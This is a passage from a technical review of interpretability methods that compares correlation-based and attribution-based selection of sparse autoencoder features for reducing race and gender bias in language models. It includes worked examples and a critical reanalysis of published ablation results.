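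*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee et al., 2026) used activation probability entropy to find neurons and autoencoder features specific to a language, then repeated the search with the same sentences rewritten in Latin letters. For Hindi and other languages with their own scripts, typically less than 30 percent of the neurons or features selected by either search were selected by both. Shuffling the words of a sentence usually changed the selection much less. Many of the features that seemed specific to Hindi were therefore responding to its script.

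In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with vocabulary. They used Cohen's d to choose the 100 features that best separated step-by-step reasoning from other text. They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated 45 to 90 percent of the chosen features.

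Autoencoders may make such mistakes more likely. A word such as "wait" is much the same each time it appears, so one feature can represent it, but reasoning takes many forms. Ma and colleagues proved, in a simplified mathematical model, that the sparsity penalty keeps the simple cue and suppresses most of the variable part. The same could happen with bias if a stereotype takes many forms but usually appears with a few typical words.

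Gamboa and colleagues' data for activation probability entropy has this kind of confound. They compared stereotyped sentences about seven topics, such as disability and religion, with neutral sentences from Wikipedia. Since the sentences chosen for disability were all stereotyped, a neuron that responds to any mention of disability would look like a neuron for disability bias. Adding sentences that mention disability without a stereotype would help distinguish the two kinds of neuron.

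Regression can remove a confound that researchers have measured. For each feature, they fit

x = α + βg + γc + error

where g is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, and c is the variable to hold fixed. They then rank features by the absolute value of β. In the formality example, β is zero once c records whether the prompt is formal.

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, used this method on mortgage applications, controlling for credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county. They wrote the applications in pairs that were identical except for the name, which was associated with either Black or white Americans. This matching already removed the confounds, so β equals the plain difference in means. The regression matters more for unmatched data, such as hospital notes on patients with different illnesses.

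Neither approach accounts for differences between the names themselves. Names associated with one group may be rarer or split into more tokens, and a feature that responds to rare words would then correlate with race even in perfectly matched applications.

### Token positions and pooling

Researchers must also choose which token to read a feature at. In the main version of their task, Shan and Mueller read it at the last token of the name or occupation. Tripathy and Buckmann read it at the final token of the application, where the model makes its decision and which can carry information from all the earlier tokens. A feature that detects a name may be active at the name and inactive at the end, so the two positions can give quite different rankings.

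Cho and colleagues ignore most of the prompt and measure feature activations while the model generates its answer. They argue that activations on the prompt reflect how the model processes its input, while activations during generation are closer to the behavior they want to change. The methods they compared against also improved when given activations from generated tokens.

For longer texts, researchers have to combine a feature's activations across tokens into one number. If the activation is 6 at one token and 0 at the other 299, its mean is 0.02 and its maximum is 6. Ahsan and Wallace take the maximum, as do Ma and colleagues. This preserves brief activations but makes the score depend on the text's length. A feature that fires at random on one token in 500 has an 18 percent chance of firing somewhere in a 100-token note and an 86 percent chance in a 1,000-token note. If the notes about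 one group are longer, the feature will correlate with that group.

The choice of pooling method can have large effects. In a test by Cho and colleagues, a model refused 45 percent of harmful requests before steering, 68 percent after steering with max pooling, and zero percent after steering with mean pooling. Pooling also determines how strongly their method amplifies the chosen features, so worse feature selection may not be the only cause of the drop. The two pooling methods are identical when the answer is a single token.

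### Computing time and data

Correlation scores need no backward pass and no stored activations. As each batch of prompts goes through the model, a program can update a few running sums and compute r at the end:

r = (nΣxy − ΣxΣy) / √((nΣx² − (Σx)²)(nΣy² − (Σy)²))

For the eight prompts above, the sums are n = 8, Σx = 13, Σy = 4, Σxy = 12, Σx² = 51 and Σy² = 4. The formula gives 44/√3,824 = 0.71, as before. Each feature needs three sums of its own (Σx, Σx² and Σxy), which makes about two million numbers for all the features in a 42-layer model with the smallest dictionaries. The memory required doesn't grow with the number of prompts.

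One forward pass provides the activations for every layer, while integrated gradients has to be repeated for each layer. Correlation can also score several labels in one run, because each extra label adds only one sum per feature. A gradient method needs new backward passes for each new target. Cho and colleagues processed 4,000 examples with a two-billion-parameter model and tested the steered model in about nine minutes on one graphics card.

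Correlation takes less computation than attribution, but it requires many prompts with different labels, while attribution can score features on a single prompt. Cho and colleagues found that their method needs at least 100 examples and that its results become stable at about 4,000. If a model gives the same answer to every prompt, the label has no variance and the correlation is undefined.

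## Why do the two methods pick different features?

The simple gradient-based attribution score described earlier is a product of two parts. For feature i on one prompt, it is

score_i = a_i × (g · d_i)

The activation a_i depends on the text the model has processed so far, while g · d_i, the gradient along the feature's decoder direction, depends on how later layers use the feature. Correlation doesn't include g · d_i, so it can be perfect for a feature that has no effect. It can also be zero for a feature that every answer relies on.

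### An example with four features

Suppose a model reads a short text about a person and answers with label A or label B. Half of the prompts are about members of one group, and group membership should not affect the answer. One layer has four features, each with an activation of 1 when active and 0 otherwise:

- A group detector is active whenever the person belongs to the group. Nothing later in the model uses it.
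- A mediator is active on the same prompts and adds 2 to the logit of label A.
- A format feature is always active and adds 3 to the logits of both labels.
- A base-rate feature is active on a random half of the prompts about each group and adds 1 to the logit of label A.

The attribution scores below are averages over all prompts, so the mediator's effect of 2 on half of them counts as 1.

| Feature | Correlation with group | Attribution to A's logit | Attribution to the gap, A − B |
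|---|---|---|---|
| Group detector | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mediator | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Format | none (it never varies) | 3 | 0 |
| Base-rate | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Correlation cannot separate the detector from the mediator because they are active on exactly the same prompts. Neither more data nor a different label would help. For example, if a researcher correlates features with the model's own answers, as Shan and Mueller do for occupations, both features have a correlation of 0.36, assuming the model picks each label as often as its probability implies.

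If the mediator fired on only 80 percent of the group's prompts, its correlation with the group would be 0.82, and every perfect detector would rank above it. A real dictionary may contain many detectors, along with proxies such as the formal-language feature described earlier.

Like the list-format feature in the earlier example, the format feature ranks first when the target is A's logit, but its score drops to zero when the target is the gap. Using A's log-probability as the target only partly fixes this. If all the other words in the vocabulary together have the same weight in the softmax as one token with a logit of 0, removing the mediator lowers A's log-probability by 0.22 on average, and removing the format feature lowers it by 0.19.

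Removing each feature in turn has these effects on how often the model chooses A over B:

| Feature removed | A, group | A, others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 61.6% | 30.1 points |
| Group detector | 91.7% | 61.6% | 30.1 points |
| Mediator | 61.6% | 61.6% | 0 |
| Format | 91.7% | 61.6% | 30.1 points |
| Base-rate | 88.1% | 50.0% | 38.1 points |

Removing the format feature does not change the bias, but it makes the model worse at the task. Under the same assumption about other words, the share of answers that are valid labels falls from 98.9 to 82.6 percent.

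The base-rate feature makes the model favor A equally for both groups, so whether removing it reduces bias depends on how bias is defined. Removing it reduces bias if that means a departure from an even split between the labels. If bias means a difference between groups, removing the feature slightly increases it, because one group's rate of answering A was close to the ceiling and falls by less than the other group's.

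We can separate these two kinds of bias with a further subtraction, taking the average gap attribution over the group's prompts minus the average over the other prompts. The result is 2 for the mediator and 0 for the other three features. Contrasting the labels removes features that support both labels equally, and contrasting the groups as well removes features that have the same average effect in both groups.

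### Overlap between rankings in a real model

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis et al., 2026) compared two rankings of the same 16,384 features in Gemma 2 9B. The model had to judge factual statements as true or false under an instruction to answer deceptively. One ranking measured how closely each feature's decoder direction matched a linear probe for truth. The other used the gradient of the gap between the logits of "True" and "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, though chance alone would produce an overlap of about 0.6.

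Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13 percent of the model's answers, compared with 6 percent for 16 features that ranked high only for the probe and 1 percent for 16 random features. The gap between the first two groups was smaller on statements not used in the ranking, where removing larger sets changed 12.2 and 8.5 percent of answers.

Neither ranking used the features' activation. When Tiwari and colleagues selected features by both their match with the probe and their activation, removing 16 of them changed 17.6 percent of the answers. Much of the probe's poor performance therefore came from leaving out activation. Correlation scores do use activation, so the probe's result does not show how well they work.

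High activation doesn't guarantee that a feature influences the output either. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) reports about 103 active features per example and concludes that well over half of all features have no influence on the output.

Correlation can also miss information that the model uses. Tripathy and Buckmann ranked features by their association with race in mortgage applications and found no recognizable race features, even though steering showed that racial information affected the model's credit decisions. They suggest the information may be spread over many features, or that a dictionary of about 16,000 features was too small to isolate it.

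### Redundant features

Now suppose the mediator has a duplicate, and either one alone is enough to add the full 2 to label A, like the two sufficient features in the earlier example. The indirect effect and the simple gradient estimate are then both zero for each feature, while each has a correlation score of 1.

Language models contain backups of this kind, although researchers have studied them mainly in attention heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in GPT-2 small. The model reads "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and has to continue with "Mary". Three heads are mainly responsible for producing the name. But removing all three lowers the logit gap between the right and wrong names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads take over. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times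 as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) is about this kind of self-repair, which is usually partial. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) cites a study in which the backups restored about 70 percent of the lost effect.

Gong and colleagues proved that a fully dormant backup can be impossible to distinguish from an irrelevant component while the main components are in place. The two can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when removed alone. Correlation can find a duplicate that is active, but it gives a dormant backup and an irrelevant component the same score if their activations are identical.

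Researchers can find backup heads by removing the main components first and then measuring how much each remaining component's effect has grown. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.941 at identifying the eight backup heads, compared with 0.665 for the best attribution method that used only the intact model. It requires researchers to know the main components already.

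Attribution can also miss a component that has no backup. *AtP* (2024) describes cancellation, in which a component affects the output along several routes and the estimated effects nearly cancel out. A small error in any of these estimates can then hide a real effect. The proposed remedy is to recompute the scores several times, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time.

However, redundant components can have unusually large gradients. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found such components in tiny four-layer models trained to sort numbers. Removing one of them reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together reduced it by 43.8. Ye measured the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, which is not the attribution score used in work on bias, but the result is a reason not to assume that redundant components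 always rank low.

### Input features and output features

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives the most direct evidence that the features that detect something often differ from those that affect the output. It distinguishes input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text, from output features, which mainly affect what the model writes.

Their measures start from the logit lens, a method that applies the model's final step to a feature's decoder direction, as if no other layers came in between. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and they keep the 20 highest as the feature's list, L. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens, T, that appear in L:

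S_in = |T ∩ L| / |T|

If a feature fires most strongly on "primary" and its list consists of spellings of "primary", its input score is high.

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature strongly. They then find the token in L that the model now ranks highest and compute

P = (1 − r / |V|) × p

where r is the token's rank, p is its probability and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the term in brackets stays above 0.99 for any token in the top 2,000. In practice, then, the score is close to the increase in the token's probability.

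Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, 2,600 in the 2B model and 4,200 in the 9B model. In the first half of each model, input scores tended to be high and output scores were near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between usually scored low on both measures, and few features scored high on both.

Two features from the 2B model illustrate the difference. The first, in layer 8, fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it moderately does little, and amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". The second, in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it makes the model write fluently about a girl's hair.

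The output score was tested as a predictor of successful steering by counting how often words from a feature's list appeared in generated continuations of up to 20 tokens. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 per continuation for all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with an output score of at least 0.9. Selecting the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Part of the improvement comes from selecting later layers, since using only features from those layers raised the average to about 0.8. The test is somewhat circular, because the output score and the count of successes rely on the same list of words.

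### Results on AxBench

AxBench, a steering benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, offers a more independent test. A language model reads the steered text and rates it from 0 to 2 on whether it includes a given concept, follows the user's instruction and is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any one of them gives a zero overall. Wu and colleagues found that autoencoder features did badly. Arad and colleagues argued that poor selection was partly to blame and repeated the test on Gemma 2 9B:

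| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder features, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA (training a small set of extra weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They report a two- to threefold improvement of their filtered result over the original one. Compared with their own unfiltered result, the filter raised the score by 86 percent at layer 20 and 21 percent at layer 31. The filtered scores also leave out every concept whose feature failed the filter, but the LoRA and prompting scores include those concepts. The results therefore show that the filter finds features that steer better than average, but not that autoencoders can steer toward any chosen concept almost as well as LoRA can.

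The benefit may not extend to other models. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, applied the output-score filter to 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B and saw no improvement. Their figures imply that the filter did about 6 percent worse than no filter, averaged over levels of strictness. They also used a different judge, instructions and rule for setting the steering strength, so the model's size may not explain the different result.

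Selecting features by their activations can also work better than the distinction between input and output features suggests. *Steering LLMs?* chose features whose activations matched users' topic tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With several sets of tags, steering with these features worked about as well as LoRA. The procedure also filtered features by output score, but removing this filter made only a modest difference.

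Other results are less favorable to selecting features by their activations. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can do this kind of research, found that several agents identified features that separated two sets of texts almost perfectly, but very few of those features steered the model reliably. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found across several tasks that picking the features with the highest statistical scores did not give the best steering.

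One possible explanation is that topics are an easy case. A feature for baseball probably fires on words about baseball and also makes the model more likely to produce them, so a feature that detects the topic well also controls it well. A stereotype connects two different things, such as an occupation and a gender, so a feature that detects one may not promote the other.

### From detection to association

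Features often respond to one concept and promote a related one. Liu and colleagues described the inputs and outputs of 215 features in Gemma 2 2B and found this pattern in 64 percent of them. In only 29 percent did the input and output have the same meaning, and in the other 7 percent they had no evident connection. These categories involve some judgment, and two human raters agreed on only 70 percent of a sample.

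Some features respond to one concept and promote words related to another. A feature that responds to tourism promotes place names such as "Malibu" and "Kauai", one that responds to currencies promotes "Somalia", "Iraqi" and "Mexican", and one that responds to "alone" promotes "horrible" and "disgusting". A feature could similarly respond to "engineer" and promote "Male". The texts that activate it might be entirely about engineering, so a search for features that correlate with the gender in the text could miss it.

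An autoencoder's encoder detects features, and its decoder writes them to the residual stream. The two have separate weights, so a feature can detect one thing and write another. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compared the encoder directions with the model's representations of input tokens, and the decoder directions with its representations of output tokens.

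In Llama-3.1-8B, features with a clear meaning on the input side were concentrated in the early layers and almost absent after the first third of the model. The share of features with a clear meaning on the output side rose from near zero to more than half in the last layer. This supports Arad and colleagues' general account in a different model family.

The pattern was different in Gemma 2, which uses the same vectors for input and output tokens. Clear meanings on the input or output side were common in early and late layers and rarer in the middle. The shared vectors may be why the input score works in Gemma, where the logit lens can recover the word that an early feature detects. Llama has separate vectors, so the same score could miss these early features there.

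Some features matter because they affect which earlier tokens the next layer attends to. Liu and Deng identified such features and found that removing one typically changed the relevant attention at least nine times as much as removing a comparable feature. Such a feature could carry a bias by directing attention to a person's name, even if the texts that activate it and the words it promotes have nothing to do with demographics. Attribution can detect this because the gradient passes through the later attention layers, which the logit lens skips.

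*Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found a separate problem on the encoder side, using images of faces. Features that detected gender represented something more like "human and male" or "human and female". Removing them also removed information about traits such as hair. Subtracting the features for one gender from those for the other canceled the shared human part and left a direction for gender alone. Contrasts can therefore improve detection as well as attribution.

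### Concepts and functions

Real models have features like the format feature in the example. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) distinguish features tied to particular information, such as the country a city is in, from features tied to an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. They call the first kind value-like and the second pointer-like, by analogy with programming.

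Researchers searched for function features in Gemma 2 2B using four tasks, including copying random words and completing made-up rules. A feature qualified if it was active on at least 90 percent of a task's examples, regardless of the words in them. Between 4 and 78 of about 65,000 features qualified, depending on the task and the type of autoencoder. None of these was among the features the researchers had selected separately for facts about cities and countries.

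In one task, the model had to find trigger words in a list and give the label assigned to them. Removing nine function features cut its accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6 percent on average. A feature that is active on nearly every prompt can correlate only weakly with a balanced group label, so a correlation score would rank these function features low despite their importance. Attribution to a single answer would probably rank many of them high.

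Attribution to the gap between labels may still pick out features that transmit the model's answer whether or not it is biased. Suppose a feature adds 2 to the score of whichever label the earlier layers favor, which is A on some prompts and B on others. Its gap attribution is then +2 or −2, so over a balanced set the signed average is zero but the average absolute value is 2. If the earlier layers favor A for one group and B for the other, a contrast between groups would also flag the feature, correctly, because it does transmit the bias. But it also transmits correct answers, so removing it would damage recognition as well as reduce stereotyping.

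Hoang and colleagues found that removing a feature seldom has one consistent effect. Only 3 of the 239 function features pushed the output in the same direction across prompts. Of the 7,715 concept features that could be tested in one autoencoder, only 5 had a single direction of effect, although more had effects that varied in a limited number of ways. Individual features would need to be checked to learn how this variation produces side effects.

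### What a feature can do and what it did

An output score measures the effect a feature can have when someone amplifies it on a neutral prompt, while attribution measures the effect it had on a particular prompt. This matches the earlier distinction between features that could cause a text and features that did. A feature can therefore be high on one measure and low on the other. A feature for the word "Male" might have a high output score but be inactive when the model labels engineers. The format feature might have a low output score, since it promotes no particular word, and still be essential to the task.

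Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why the prompt matters so much. Suppose a small edit v to the residual stream changes the logits by Jv, and r equals 1 for words that express a concept and 0 for all others. The change in the concept's total probability is then approximately

ΔP ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv)

The standard deviations σ and the correlation run over the vocabulary, weighted by each token's current probability. The first factor, capacity, measures how much the edit changes the output at all. The last, alignment, measures whether the change favors the concept's words. The middle factor, responsiveness, depends only on the concept's current probability q:

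σ(r) = √(q(1 − q))

If "Male" has a probability of 0.5 in a labeling task and 0.0001 after the neutral prompt "In my experience,", responsiveness is 0.5 in the task and 0.01 on the neutral prompt. With other factors equal, a small edit would move the probability 50 times as far in the task. A neutral prompt can therefore give a poor estimate of a feature's effect where the bias occurs.

In tests on four models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced an edit's effect by 84 percent, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95 percent. When alignment was low, an edit could suppress the concept it was meant to promote. The same direction could be well aligned on one prompt and badly aligned on another.

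Shafran and Geva also trained linear probes that could use only directions that the later layers were sensitive to. These probes were 3 percent less accurate than ordinary ones at detecting a concept, but their median steering performance was 17 to 118 percent better, depending on the model. Ordinary probes are trained only to detect the concept, so their training does not favor these directions.

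## What happened when both methods were tested on race and gender bias?

In a paper published in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, Shan and Mueller compared the two scores on social bias. They used each score to choose features in Gemma 2 9B, ablated them, and measured stereotyping and recognition. Removing features chosen by attribution cut race bias by about a third, while removing those chosen by correlation increased it. The two methods gave almost the same result for gender bias, and neither changed it much.

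### The experiment

The model was the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, which Google trained further to follow requests. The test words were 41 occupations and 400 first names, with 50 names for each combination of two genders and four races (Black, White, Asian and Hispanic). The Asian names came from separate sources because the dataset that supplied the others had none. The occupations come from WinoBias, an older test of gender bias, and range from nurse and janitor to sheriff and CEO.

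Each prompt lists eight words and asks the model to write eight lines in the form "Word - Label". Every name appears four times and every occupation eight times, in shuffled groups. That makes 200 prompts for each of the two name tasks and 41 for each of the three occupation tasks (race, gender and education), or 523 in total. The model always writes its most probable token, so an occupation's eight answers can differ only because the other words in the list differ. A second version of every prompt asks for the label before the word.

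Shan and Mueller ablated the top 100 features per layer from each ranking, along with two sets made by comparing the lists:

- **Intersection:** the features on both lists.
- **Difference:** the attribution features that are not on the correlation list.

They thought the intersection of the two lists might be the most precise set, though it could miss relevant features. They chose 100 features for the attribution list because that many held most of the attribution in nearly every layer. They made the correlation list the same length without justifying that choice separately.

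The ablation sets the features to zero at the last token of each name or occupation, just before the model writes the dash and the label. Features found on one task are also tested on others. For example, the features that score highest when the model labels names by race can be removed while it assigns races to occupations.

### Race

| Features found on | Set removed | Accuracy on names | KL on occupations |
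|---|---|---|---|
| (none removed) | | 0.949 | 0.910 |
| Names | Attribution | 0.929 | 0.599 |
| Names | Correlation | 0.952 | 1.125 |
| Names | Intersection | 0.951 | 1.784 |
| Names | Difference | 0.931 | 0.615 |
| Occupations | Attribution | 0.943 | 0.700 |
| Occupations | Correlation | 0.811 | 1.011 |
| Occupations | Intersection | 0.946 | 0.911 |
| Occupations | Difference | 0.945 | 0.653 |

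Attribution features found on names reduced the KL divergence on occupations by 34 percent. They also reduced accuracy on names by two percentage points, or 32 of 1,600 labels. Because the features were not chosen on occupations, the drop in KL divergence cannot come from fitting the selection to the test prompts.

The 34 percent drop arguably understates the effect, because random guessing would not give a KL of zero either. Eight random picks rarely split evenly among four races. A split of four, two, one and one gives a KL of 0.25, and the average over all random picks is 0.32. After subtracting that average, the bias roughly halved, from 0.59 to 0.28.

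The improvement varied across occupations. KL fell by 1.45 for "sheriff", 1.27 for "engineer", 1.09 for "cashier" and 0.99 for "developer", and these four account for nearly 40 percent of the net reduction. It rose for some others, including "janitor" (0.36) and "carpenter" (0.26). The figures for single occupations are very imprecise because each is based on eight answers. The average is more reliable, since a fall of this size requires at least about two dozen changed answers.

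The correlation results are harder to explain. The features that correlate best with the race of a name should include the model's best race detectors, yet removing them left accuracy on names at 0.952. Either the model has other features that detect race, or later tokens can still get the information from elsewhere in the name. By contrast, removing the features that correlate with race on *occupations* reduced the number of correct labels on names by 221.

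This may be because the correlation label for occupations is the model's own prediction. A feature that tracks the predictions may help transmit whichever race label the model is about to write, and the model would need such a feature for names too. Chance correlations, which are likely with only 41 occupations, probably also contributed.

Removing the intersection gave the worst result, an average KL of 1.784. The highest possible KL for four races is 2, so if all eight answers were valid, at least 60 percent of the occupations got the same race every time. The effects of removing the sets also aren't additive. Removing the intersection alone nearly doubled the bias, but removing it together with the rest of the attribution list gave 0.599, slightly better than removing the rest alone (0.615). Whether those shared features reduce or increase bias depends on which other features are still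 in place, so nobody could have predicted the result from their individual scores.

Missing answers may have inflated some of these scores. Shan and Mueller discard invalid labels, and the fewer answers remain for an occupation, the more lopsided they tend to look. Random guessing gives an average KL of 0.32 with eight answers and 0.44 with six. Across all tasks, ablating the intersection changed the number of answers by more than a quarter for 21 percent of occupations, compared with 16 percent for correlation and about 2 percent for attribution. Missing answers may therefore explain part of the apparent increase in bias under correlation and intersection, but they cannot explain the decrease under attribution, because losing answers raises the score.

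### Gender

| Features found on | Set removed | Accuracy on names | KL on occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none removed) | | 0.873 | 0.686 |
| Names | Attribution | 0.880 | 0.644 |
| Names | Correlation | 0.875 | 0.656 |
| Names | Intersection | 0.875 | 0.688 |
| Names | Difference | 0.881 | 0.638 |
| Occupations | Attribution | 0.873 | 0.662 |
| Occupations | Correlation | 0.876 | 0.690 |
| Occupations | Intersection | 0.875 | 0.693 |
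| Occupations | Difference | 0.873 | 0.663 |

Shan and Mueller describe the first attribution result, 6.1 percent less bias and slightly higher accuracy, as the optimal trade-off. The reduction in bias is tiny in absolute terms, a total of about 1.72 in KL across 41 occupations. They report that nearly all occupations kept exactly the same KL and a few improved, such as "cook" (0.59), "CEO" (0.54) and "supervisor" (0.54). Those three improvements add up to 1.67.

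In the earlier example, changing one of eight identical answers lowered KL by 0.54. When only seven answers are valid, changing one lowers it by 0.59. The measured improvement in gender bias is therefore equivalent to changing about three answers out of 328, and the gap between attribution (0.644) and correlation (0.656) is equivalent to changing about one.

The gender results are therefore weak evidence about which method is better. They are also weak evidence for the broader claim that Shan and Mueller draw from them, that gender stereotypes are largely separate from the ability to recognize gender, because an edit that hardly changes the stereotypes would probably leave recognition intact.

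Veloso and Schütze (2026) tested stronger edits in *GKnow* and found that a model's gender stereotypes are closely connected to its knowledge of words that do have a gender, such as "sister". They used integrated gradients to find the neurons that contribute most to stereotyped answers, such as the gender of a "nurturing person". They then set those neurons to zero and tested the model on both kinds of wording. The table shows how often each model preferred the expected answer before and after they edited 50 neurons. The results for zeroing come from Llama-3.1-8B, while those for setting neurons to their average come from both Llama and Olmo-7B.

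| Edit | Stereotyped prompts | Factual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, zero | 78.8% → 52.5% | 100% → 89.6% |
| Llama, average | 78.8% → 68.8% | 100% → 98.9% |
| Olmo, average | 77.5% → 61.3% | 98.9% → 73.1% |

In Olmo, the edit damaged factual answers more than stereotyped ones. The second row is more encouraging. It is also the closest to Shan and Mueller's method if, as they argue, zeroing autoencoder features amounts to averaging the underlying activations. But the safest edit Veloso and Schütze tried, which removed only neurons that ranked high for stereotyped prompts and not for factual ones, did not change any preferred answers.

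On the stereotyped prompts, zeroing reduced Llama's answers with the other gender from 21.3 to 17.5 percent and raised neutral answers ("they" or "person", depending on the prompt) from 0 to 30 percent. Shan and Mueller's prompts allow only "Male" or "Female", so a similar shift in their model would have appeared as invalid answers.

For race, Shan and Mueller have better evidence that stereotyping and recognition are separate, because the edit changed many occupation labels and few name labels. Their conclusions are not entirely consistent, however. They summarize the two as mechanistically independent, but also describe race bias as deeply entangled with recognition, citing the results in which accuracy fell or bias rose.

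### Pronouns in ordinary sentences

Shan and Mueller also tried the edits on Winogender, a set of 720 sentences in which a model must work out who a pronoun refers to. In a sentence like "The engineer told the client that she had fixed the fault", a model that relies on stereotypes may decide that "she" is the client. In 240 of the sentences, the correct answer goes against the usual gender of the occupation. The edits removed features found on the gender-occupation task at every other layer.

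| Set removed | All 720 sentences | 240 stereotype-defying sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.785 | 0.696 |
| Attribution | 0.814 | 0.796 |
| Correlation | 0.813 | 0.786 |
| Intersection | 0.811 | 0.783 |
| Difference | 0.812 | 0.789 |

The model edited using attribution did substantially better than the unedited model on stereotype-defying sentences, getting 24 more of them right. The published accuracies imply that it got slightly worse at the other sentences with "he" or "she", falling from 87 to 85 percent. The gap between the two kinds of sentence therefore shrank from about 17 points to 5. We would expect this if the model relied less on stereotypes, whereas a general improvement at the task would have raised accuracy on both kinds.

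The choice of method made almost no difference, however. Attribution's lead over correlation on the 240 sentences is two or three cases. (It may be nearer four, because correlation's separate accuracies for "he" and "she" average 0.780, not the reported 0.786.)

The intersection and the difference also did about equally well, which is odd because the two sets by definition have no features in common. Removing one raised accuracy on the stereotype-defying sentences to 0.783, and removing the other raised it to 0.789. The stereotype may depend on features in both sets, so that removing either set is enough to weaken it. Or the improvement may have little to do with which features are removed, and an arbitrary set might work just as well.

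### Fluency and valid answers

Shan and Mueller checked for damage by measuring the share of valid labels and the output's perplexity according to GPT-2 Large, an older language model.

| Set removed | Change in perplexity | Valid labels |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | +30.0% | 92.5% |
| Difference | +29.2% | 93.6% |
| Correlation | +4.1% | 95.6% |
| Intersection | −0.4% | 92.4% |

On average, attribution raises perplexity much more than correlation does, but the increase differs greatly between tasks. Perplexity rose by only 3.4 percent for the attribution features found on names and race, the ones that reduced race bias most, but by 70.5 percent for those found on occupations and gender. Shan and Mueller compare the 70.5 percent increase with a 6.1 percent reduction in bias, but that reduction came from the features found on names. The features found on occupations reduced gender bias by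 only 3.5 percent, so the trade-off is even worse than their comparison suggests.

Because the output is a list of labels rather than prose, higher perplexity here mostly means stray punctuation and irregular spacing. GPT-2 has stereotypes itself, so it may also assign lower probability to unstereotyped labels. But the gender labels hardly changed, so this effect is unlikely to explain a 70 percent increase.

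The share of valid labels also varied by task, from above 98 percent for both gender tasks to only 73.6 percent for race and occupations, averaged over the methods. Shan and Mueller don't report this share for the unedited model. Some of the invalid answers may be refusals or evasions that the model would have given without the edits, since a model trained to be polite might decline to assign a race to a janitor.

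### Putting the label first

When the prompts asked for the label before the word, every method reduced accuracy on names, and race bias generally rose. For gender, attribution and correlation lowered both bias and accuracy, and the difference set had the best balance between the two. Shan and Mueller conclude that race associations are more entangled with the model's ability to make predictions than gender associations are.

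The increase in bias, at least, has a simpler explanation. The next table shows the KL of three unedited models as a share of the highest possible value. On this scale, random guessing with eight answers gives about 0.10 for gender and 0.16 for race.

| Model | Gender, label last | Gender, label first | Race, label last | Race, label first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.686 | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.148 |
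| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.761 | 0.131 | 0.667 | 0.414 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.768 | 0.483 | 0.540 | 0.171 |

With the label first, Gemma's race labels for occupations were already as even as random guesses, so there was no measurable bias to remove, and almost any disturbance would have made the score worse. There was still a good deal of gender bias, and the edits reduced it.

The edit also comes too late. Shan and Mueller zero features at the last token of the first item on the line, which in this version is the label, so the model has already produced the label by then. As they describe it, the edit can affect the word that follows and the labels on later lines, but not the label on the same line. The attribution target also changes, from the probability of a label to the probability of the word after it. A feature that helps the model copy the next occupation from the prompt could then score high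 without affecting stereotypes.

The table also shows that a bias score can depend heavily on where the label is placed. Moving the label to the front of the line cut Llama 3.1 8B's gender score from 0.761 to 0.131 without any change to the model, a far larger effect than any feature ablation in the study had.

### Other models

Shan and Mueller repeated the experiment on the smaller Gemma 2 2B with the label last, because the model kept writing the word first even when the label was supposed to come first. Attribution reduced gender bias by about 24 percent, compared with 6 percent in the larger model, and slightly improved accuracy on names. The larger percentage doesn't necessarily mean a stronger result, because the small model's gender score started at only 0.115, barely above the 0.10 expected from random guessing. A 24 percent reduction is less than 0.03 and takes the score below the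 random level.

For race, attribution lowered the small model's bias by 2.5 to 3.9 percent and raised its accuracy on names by 6 to 8 percent. Removing the correlation features found on names increased bias by 8 percent. These effects went in the same direction as in the larger model, but the small model identified the race of names only 61.8 percent of the time before any edit. Shan and Mueller consider its results hard to interpret.

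The comparison was not possible on Llama because the available autoencoders gave attribution scores that were zero or too low to be useful. The paper gives no reason for these scores. The favorable result for attribution on race therefore comes from one model and one prompt format.

### Competence or format?

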